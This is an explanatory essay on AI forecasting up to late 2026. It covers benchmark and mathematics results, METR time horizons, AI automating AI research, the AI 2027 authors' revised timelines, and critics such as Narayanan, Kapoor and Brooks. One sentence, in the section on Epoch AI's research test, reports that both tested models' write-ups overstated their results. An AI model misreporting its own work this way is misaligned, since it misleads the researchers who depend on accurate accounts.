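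The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has questioned several hundred experts repeatedly since 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Few people who expected a success so soon would have given a figure as low as 60 percent for 2040, although one early success does not refute the forecast. Most of the panel's other forecasts cannot be checked yet, including that AI will assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030.

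Some recent forecasts were too high. Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the actual score as 81 percent. OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which may have lowered scores.

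### Benchmark and mathematics results to December 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper and reported that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. They thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 percent by the end of the year, and the best results by then were close to that. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable could use tools, so its score is not exactly comparable with those from 2025.

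Exam questions are a poor guide to paid work, so the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which people judge its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

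That is about four doublings in just over a year. The score cannot double twice more without passing 100 percent, so an exponential curve fitted to it would fail almost immediately. Even if the underlying ability kept growing steadily, the score would follow an S-curve.

Unsolved problems in mathematics have no such ceiling. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In early December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

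*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 problems on one day in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. By comparison, mathematicians marked 111 problems as solved in 20 months on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions, and some of those solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The two collections differ in difficulty, but the pace has clearly increased.

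The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected that in about 2059 AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. The survey's definition also required the AI to choose which theorems to prove. The 2026 results mostly concern problems that people had already posed, so they do not fully meet this definition.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

Forecasts of when AI would take over particular jobs have often been too early. Companies made several such promises about driverless cars:

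| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in one metropolitan area |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their driverless-car company in 2022 |
| Lyft's John Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
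| Waymo, 2018: enough cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025 |

The table lists well-known failed forecasts by people who had something to sell, so it cannot be used to estimate how often AI forecasts are wrong. Waymo's forecast is the most useful because it specified a number of trips. Four years after the target date, the company was providing about a fourteenth of that number.

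Waymo was nevertheless giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

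Self-driving cars were delayed partly because driving requires very high reliability. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a successful 100-mile demonstration provides almost no evidence about whether a car is safe enough to use. By contrast, a programmer can use an AI assistant that often makes mistakes, as long as checking its work is quicker than writing the code.

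In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and radiologists' pay had risen 48 percent since 2015. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images.

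Even an AI that read images perfectly would not have replaced radiologists. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and other doctors, supervised scans and taught. Hospitals face legal and insurance obstacles to using AI without a doctor, and doctors may order more images when they become quicker to read.

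Some forecasts of AI use have been too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that participants in the 2025 survey underestimated leading AI companies' revenue by about half. OpenAI, however, may have overestimated its own revenue. A news report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) put its revenue in October 2026 at $20 billion below earlier projections. Bick and colleagues also found that generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet. The clearest failures have been forecasts about whole occupations in which mistakes can kill people.

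### METR's time horizons

Stine's speed curve has a modern counterpart in a graph by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It shows how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Collect software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark automatically.
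2. Pay skilled people to attempt them, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Run an AI agent several times on each task.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The fitted curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. It measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the agent works, which is usually much less than the human time.

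Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon drastically. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 99 percent of tasks that take about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the best 50 percent horizon in each year:

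| Year | Model | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. The pace might have quickened in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The best public model then had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to just over three hours by early 2026, and doubling every four months to eight. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the eight-hour forecast, but the three-hour forecast, which came from the better-documented trend, was too low.

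Individual forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

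Nobody could check that guess with the same set of tasks. Cotra notes that the set included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks, because a team can usually divide a year-long software project into shorter jobs.

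### How much the time-horizon curve shows

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people had failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

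*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the tenfold rise in time horizons between 2023 and 2024 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it exaggerates how much the models improved.

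A bigger problem is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear success criteria, while most employees rely on knowledge of their company and its earlier decisions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the curve with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He used scores on other benchmarks to extend METR's results and estimated an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared matching models, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold.

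These ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Naam compared real work with an extrapolation, because METR could not measure horizons that long. An 80 percent threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the instructions omit something essential. Suppose again that b is 1, but that 15 percent of tasks are impossible at any length. To reach 80 percent overall, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the others, which cuts its 80 percent horizon by three quarters. If 20 percent are impossible, it has no 80 percent horizon.

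OpenAI's other figures look better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours. That implies a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, which is many times the 12 minutes at 80 percent but still well below the 12 hours METR had measured for a model released nine months earlier. Naam's main point therefore still holds. An agent's horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates the length of ordinary task it can handle.

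METR has tried to close this gap with an updated set of evaluations that includes longer and more open-ended tasks, published in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. But METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and the models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

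### Can AI do AI research?

Many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI automating AI research, because better AI would help to build its successor. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so it is unclear whether they could have invented it.

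*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Three research questions are a small sample, and the models tested are several months old. Still, like METR's results, these suggest that agents are weak at deciding what to try and judging whether it worked.

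In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, announced that the company had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail often, as the 46 percent success rate on much shorter tasks suggests. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

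### AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Its scenario runs from 2025 to the end of 2027, when automated research produces superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AI as capable as people, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had forecast. At that pace, a change forecast to take ten months would take about fifteen. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

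| Prediction in the scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Slightly ahead of the forecasters' central model, but a third slower than the graph they published, which contained an error |

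People who grade their own forecasts are often generous, as Kurzweil was when he scored his at 86 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, however, published their full list of predictions and found that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Most of their forecast was still closer to the outcome than the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 had been.

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates repeatedly. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any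 finite horizon would, and began to use the speed-up in programmers' work as an alternative measure.

The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of this much acceleration by November.

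They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all the human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Several methods led to similar dates:

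| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's main model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

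The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods overlap and rely heavily on recent evidence from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the main input to the new forecasts. When the group added an estimate that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, its main model gave a later date.

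These forecasts may also be hard to score. A company can use AI for nearly all of its research without ever having to choose between its AI researchers and its human ones, so people may still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

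## Whether AI futurism repeats the error, and tests that would show it

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 look a lot like the forecasts that failed for nuclear power and crewed spaceflight. Both extend a steep curve in the most prominent technology of their day. Several critics think the AI forecasts repeat the era-technology error. Most of these critics accept that AI is important and mainly dispute how fast it will change society.

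### What the critics argue

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of the charge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two Princeton computer scientists class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to a superintelligence beyond human control, which they consider incoherent as usually described.

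They argue that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) illustrated this with software. Models improve quickly, coding agents turn the improvement into a product, and programmers learn to use it. Organisations then have to rearrange themselves around the technology. Factories took about 40 years to do this with electricity, and Narayanan thinks the process has hardly started even in software. By his estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. AI has not shortened the rest, which includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result.

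His team also measured the reliability of models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks. It might succeed on the same 70 percent every time, or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing each task. An employer could leave the consistent agent alone with the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the erratic one did.

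This version of the charge is compatible with very rapid technical progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effects would be gradual even if its capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like had been strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects.

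Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, is more doubtful about the technology itself. Brooks (2017) listed three reasons an exponential trend can fail: it reaches a physical limit, buyers have enough, or it was never exponential. His example of buyers having enough was the iPod. The storage in a $400 model doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod that year had 128. Once the device could hold a whole music collection, few people would pay for more storage.

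Brooks classed AI among the trends that were never exponential. He described the success of deep learning, the method behind today's models, as an isolated event thirty years in the making, and saw no law that determined how often such events occur. *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, raises a related objection to Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, which assume that whenever one technology reaches its limit, another is ready to continue the growth. People who drew envelope curves of travel speed made the same assumption.

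In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. The 50-year figure looks too high for container shipping, one of his own examples. It began in 1956, and by the early 1980s ports in most countries could handle containers.

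Aerospace around 1970 is a natural comparison for anyone who says AI futurism repeats the error. In the 25 years to 1969, people had gone from flying propeller-driven fighters to landing on the Moon. Within four years, the United States had flown its last Moon mission and cancelled both its supersonic airliner and its nuclear rocket. Forecasters could have seen signs of this in the rocket equation and NASA's shrinking budget, but not in past speeds.

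The critics have been less successful at forecasting AI's abilities. In 2017 Brooks observed that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and inferred that AI was a long way from improving AI. He was right about the programs of 2017, but nine years later METR credited AI with most of the acceleration in one company's research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By July 2026 Narayanan described it as achievable in the laboratory. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

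### John Kay's charge against computing

The British economist John Kay made a similar charge in *The future is not what it used to be* in 1998, when many Americans believed that computers and the internet had created a "new economy". Like Albright later, he noticed that Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of likely innovations was much better on electronics than on anything else. Someone in 1966 who projected recent trends forward would have expected far more change in transport, materials, drugs and lifestyles than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

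Kay concluded that one extraordinary sector had misled people into exaggerating how fast the whole world was changing. His main evidence was that American productivity had grown more slowly in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before. He also compared his own time with the century after 1860, when people gained cars, aeroplanes, electricity in their homes and protection from many infectious diseases, and he called internet shopping "a rather minor novelty" by comparison.

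At first his timing looked terrible. American labour productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, but it grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. The surge then ended, and over the 25 years after he wrote, productivity growth averaged about 2 percent a year, well below the 2.8 percent of the quarter-century before 1973. Transatlantic flights are also no faster than they were in 1998.

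Kay was wrong to belittle the internet, however. Online shopping now makes up about a sixth of American retail sales, and most adults in the world carry a computer connected to the internet. His criticism has proved fairly accurate about productivity but not about daily life. Both sides of an argument about whether AI is overrated could likewise claim to have been right, unless they agree beforehand on what to measure.

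### Could AI speed up its own development?

People who expect rapid change reply that AI, unlike rockets and reactors, can help design its successor. Better AI might make AI researchers more productive and eventually replace them.

How much this matters depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all AI research, that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research done each month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

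| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of successive doublings (months) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity after 24 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slower and slower |

Evidence from computer chips favours the top row. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density had doubled about 21 times over that period, so the effort needed rose by only about 14 percent per doubling. AI research could be quite different because it also requires chips for experiments. If the supply of chips cannot keep up, better software will not double the amount of research.

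METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

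Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, the company must expect or observe progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

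Her word "naive" is a fair warning. Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a feedback mechanism in 1960, yet their formula predicted an infinite world population in November 2026, a date that has now passed. A mechanism makes a forecast of accelerating growth more credible than Stine's speed curve, which had none, but it does not show when something outside the model will interrupt the growth, as smaller families did in von Foerster's case.

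Narayanan thinks people use "self-improvement" for very different achievements. One is a model proposing thousands of small changes to its own design, testing them automatically and keeping the good ones, which is a more elaborate version of what tuning software has done for years. Another, replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers, would be far harder. He expects progress mainly in qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

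He also argues that even a superintelligent system would have to wait for processes outside the laboratory. Clinical trials of a new treatment often require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as a starting point for analysis, because regulators and researchers might find ways to speed up trials, which would shorten some of the delays that critics count on.

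### Forecasts made before AI was prominent

Some people had high expectations for AI before it became prominent, which counts against the idea that its salience explains those expectations. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer would imitate a human well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. The following year he said that people should expect machines to take control eventually.

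In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is one of the things intelligent people do, a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. Supercomputers reached that speed around 2000, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached it in 2017.

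These forecasts are good evidence that people can conclude AI could be enormously important without seeing news coverage of chatbots. They are weaker evidence against the charge as a whole. All three men worked with computers, which were already a prominent technology, so salience may still have influenced them. Their dates for machine intelligence were also too early. Language models met Turing's standard about a quarter of a century late, and Good's machine has not arrived. People also remember Turing, Good and Moravec partly because AI later succeeded. Judging how impressive their forecasts were would require collecting equally bold forecasts about other obscure technologies of the 1950s and 1960s.

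### How much salience should change the odds

Technologies that transform the economy usually become prominent, and so do many that fail. Bayes' rule shows how much can be inferred from prominence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(salient | transformative) / P(salient | not transformative)

The prior odds are the odds that a technology will be transformative, before considering how salient it is. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which transformative technologies become salient divided by the rate for other technologies. If it equals 1, a technology's salience provides no information about whether it will be transformative.

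Estimating it requires a reference class. Brooks's 2026 essay starts one by naming three technologies that reshaped the economy in the twentieth century and six that attracted enormous hype without doing so. The table adds computers and four obscure failures that forecasters once took seriously.

| | Salient early | Not salient early |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | Domestic electricity, commercial air travel, computers | Shipping containers |
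| Not transformative so far | Expert systems, IBM's Watson, molecular nanotechnology, blockchain, the metaverse, Hyperloop | Ultrasonic dishwashers, moving pavements, food made from oil, tyres lit from inside |

Three of the four transformative technologies (75 percent) were salient early, compared with six of the ten others (60 percent). The likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.6 = 1.25. If someone gave a technology a 10 percent chance of being transformative, their prior odds would be 1 to 9. Learning that it was salient early would multiply those odds by 1.25, raising the probability only to about 12 percent.

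The result depends on how many forgotten failures the table includes. With only the nine technologies Brooks named, the likelihood ratio is 0.67 and the probability drops from 10 to 7 percent, because he chose his failures for their hype. With 20 obscure failures instead of four, the ratio is 3.25 and the probability rises to 27 percent. There must be thousands of obscure failures, which seems to make salience strong evidence in AI's favour.

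But adding obscure failures should also lower the prior, since it makes transformative technologies a smaller share of the class. If the prior comes from the same table, the two effects cancel exactly. The posterior odds are then the number of salient successes divided by the number of salient failures, here 3 to 6, or a one in three chance. Brooks is referring to this ratio when he complains that there are far too many episodes of extraordinary hype for each extraordinary technology.

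An enthusiast could remove expert systems and Watson from the list, arguing that both were AI and so were early stages of a single technology that later succeeded. Without them the chance is 43 percent. A critic could add nuclear power and crewed spaceflight to the salient failures, which lowers it to 27 percent. Some entries, such as blockchain, may also be too young to judge. None of these figures justifies much confidence that AI is either transformative or overrated, and they don't indicate when its effects would arrive. Forecasts have to rest mainly on evidence about AI itself.

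### Limits on power, chips, data and money

Much of AI's recent progress came from using more computing power, or compute, to train models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how far this growth could continue by 2030, measuring it in multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4. The largest run publicly known by mid-2025 had used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

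| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, relative to GPT-4 | Doublings left in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | About 9 |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | About 11 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | About 12 |

These estimates are more than two years old, and each has a range of at least a factor of ten. If growth has continued at the same pace, about six doublings remained at the end of 2026 before power would become the limit, and those would take three years.

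Power is the first limit on larger training runs because companies can make chips faster than utilities can build power stations and transmission lines. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, the output of 4 to 16 large reactors. Spreading a run over several sites makes that power easier to supply, since no single grid has to provide it all. Chip production depends heavily on a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. New chip factories take years to build.

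The data estimate includes images, video and artificially generated text, but text written by people is scarcer. Epoch AI put the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and developers were training models on as many as 36 trillion in 2025, which leaves room for about three doublings. Developers usually enlarge a model along with its data, so compute grows roughly with the square of the amount of text, and three doublings of text allow about six of compute. AI can generate more training material where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Generated material helps much less with tasks that require judgment, where Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in performance.

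Money may be the tightest limit on AI's growth. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. That is about 2 percent of America's annual economic output, whereas NASA received about 0.7 percent at its peak in 1966. If spending doubled every year, it would exceed $5 trillion by 2029, or about a sixth of the economy. Investors would stop long before that unless AI companies were earning enormous revenue. Forecasters who extend AI's growth without asking who will pay for it repeat the mistake people made about Apollo.

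AI could still improve after compute stopped growing this fast. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months because of better methods. But researchers use large amounts of compute to discover and test many of those methods, so progress in methods would probably slow too, unless AI made the research much more efficient.

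A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive before any of these physical limits took effect. The limits matter more for a forecast that needs compute to keep quadrupling every year until 2035. That would take about 17 doublings from the end of 2026, far more than any of the estimates allow.

### Seven tests applied to five technologies

A forecaster could ask these questions about any prominent technology:

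1. What quantity are people extrapolating? Records and test scores are weaker guides to social effects than cost or use.
2. How many doublings remain before the nearest known limit?
3. Does cost fall as performance rises?
4. Does demand grow enough to pay for the next improvement?
5. Do unrelated industries use the technology and invent things with it?
6. Have earlier forecasts been too high or too low?
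7. Do forecasts consider rival technologies that could do the same job?

The table applies them using only what people could have known at each date. Most entries are rough judgments.

| Test | Human speed, 1965 | Nuclear power, 1970 | Electricity, 1900 | Semiconductors, 1975 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Record speed | Planned capacity | Range of uses | Components per chip at the lowest cost | Test scores, task length, compute |
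| Doublings to the limit | 1 or 2 with chemical rockets | About 6 to supply all American electricity | More than 4 in factories | More than 20 | About 6 for compute, unknown for ability |
| Falling cost | No | Unclear, with estimates rising | Yes | Yes | Yes for a given ability, no for the best models |
| Growing demand | Mostly from governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly paid for by investors |
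| Unrelated industries | Few | Few | Many | Many | Many, but mostly for a small part of their work |
| Past forecasts | Too low | Apparently too low | No good record | About right | Too low for tests, too high for cars and radiologists |
| Rivals considered | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |

Forecasters' past records are the least useful warning of overestimates. In 1965 people had just seen spaceflight arrive years ahead of the 1957 forecasts. By 1970 forecasters had been raising their estimates of nuclear capacity for eight years. In both cases the underestimates came shortly before the largest overestimates, probably because forecasters corrected for their earlier caution just as growth was about to slow. Forecasters have also underestimated AI test scores, but today's bolder forecasts could still be too high.

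The tests of cost and spread separate the cases best. By 1970 demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and nuclear power had plenty of room to grow. The only reasons to doubt the nuclear projections were uncertain construction costs and the narrow range of uses. The extrapolation of human speed fails nearly every test. A forecaster who applied the tests honestly could have rejected Stine's speed curve in 1965, but might well have accepted the nuclear projections in 1970.

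AI looks more like electricity and semiconductors in its demand and spread than like speed or nuclear power. Its rising costs are less worrying than they seem, because chip factories also became more expensive while the price of each component fell. The main difference from semiconductors is that Moore could see room for decades of progress in the physics of silicon, whereas AI companies can see about three more years of growth in compute at the current rate. Nobody knows how many doublings of ability AI has left, or even what unit to measure ability in.

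The question about rivals also deserves more attention in AI forecasting. Brooks calls the usual mistake a "Hollywood scenario", in which the world stays the same except for one new technology. His example is the film *Blade Runner*, where a detective calls an almost perfectly humanlike robot from a payphone. Ordinary software, cheaper sensors or better-organised workplaces might do some of the jobs people expect AI to do. People will also use weaker AI to adapt to stronger AI.

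Only the column for AI is a genuine forecast, because the other four outcomes are already clear.

### Separate verdicts on capability and social change

Forecasts of AI capability have so far not repeated the error for tasks that a computer can mark. Forecasters who extended recent trends did better than those who expected AI to stall, and the physical limits leave room for two or three more years of similar growth. The criticism may still plausibly apply to open-ended work, where agents have done much worse, and to forecasts well beyond 2030, which depend on better methods or AI-driven research replacing the growth in compute.

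The critics, however, have the better record on the speed of social change. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI could not yet do, from start to finish, any job that existed in 2022. Narayanan points out that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat advanced AI less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions.

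But critics may also be underestimating how fast adoption is changing. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited figures that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By August 2025, Bick and colleagues put the share of working hours at about 6 percent. The estimates are not strictly comparable, but if the share doubled every year, it would reach about half of all working hours in the second half of 2028, whereas the critics expect adoption to take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that even slow change can differ in kind from the changes earlier technologies brought.

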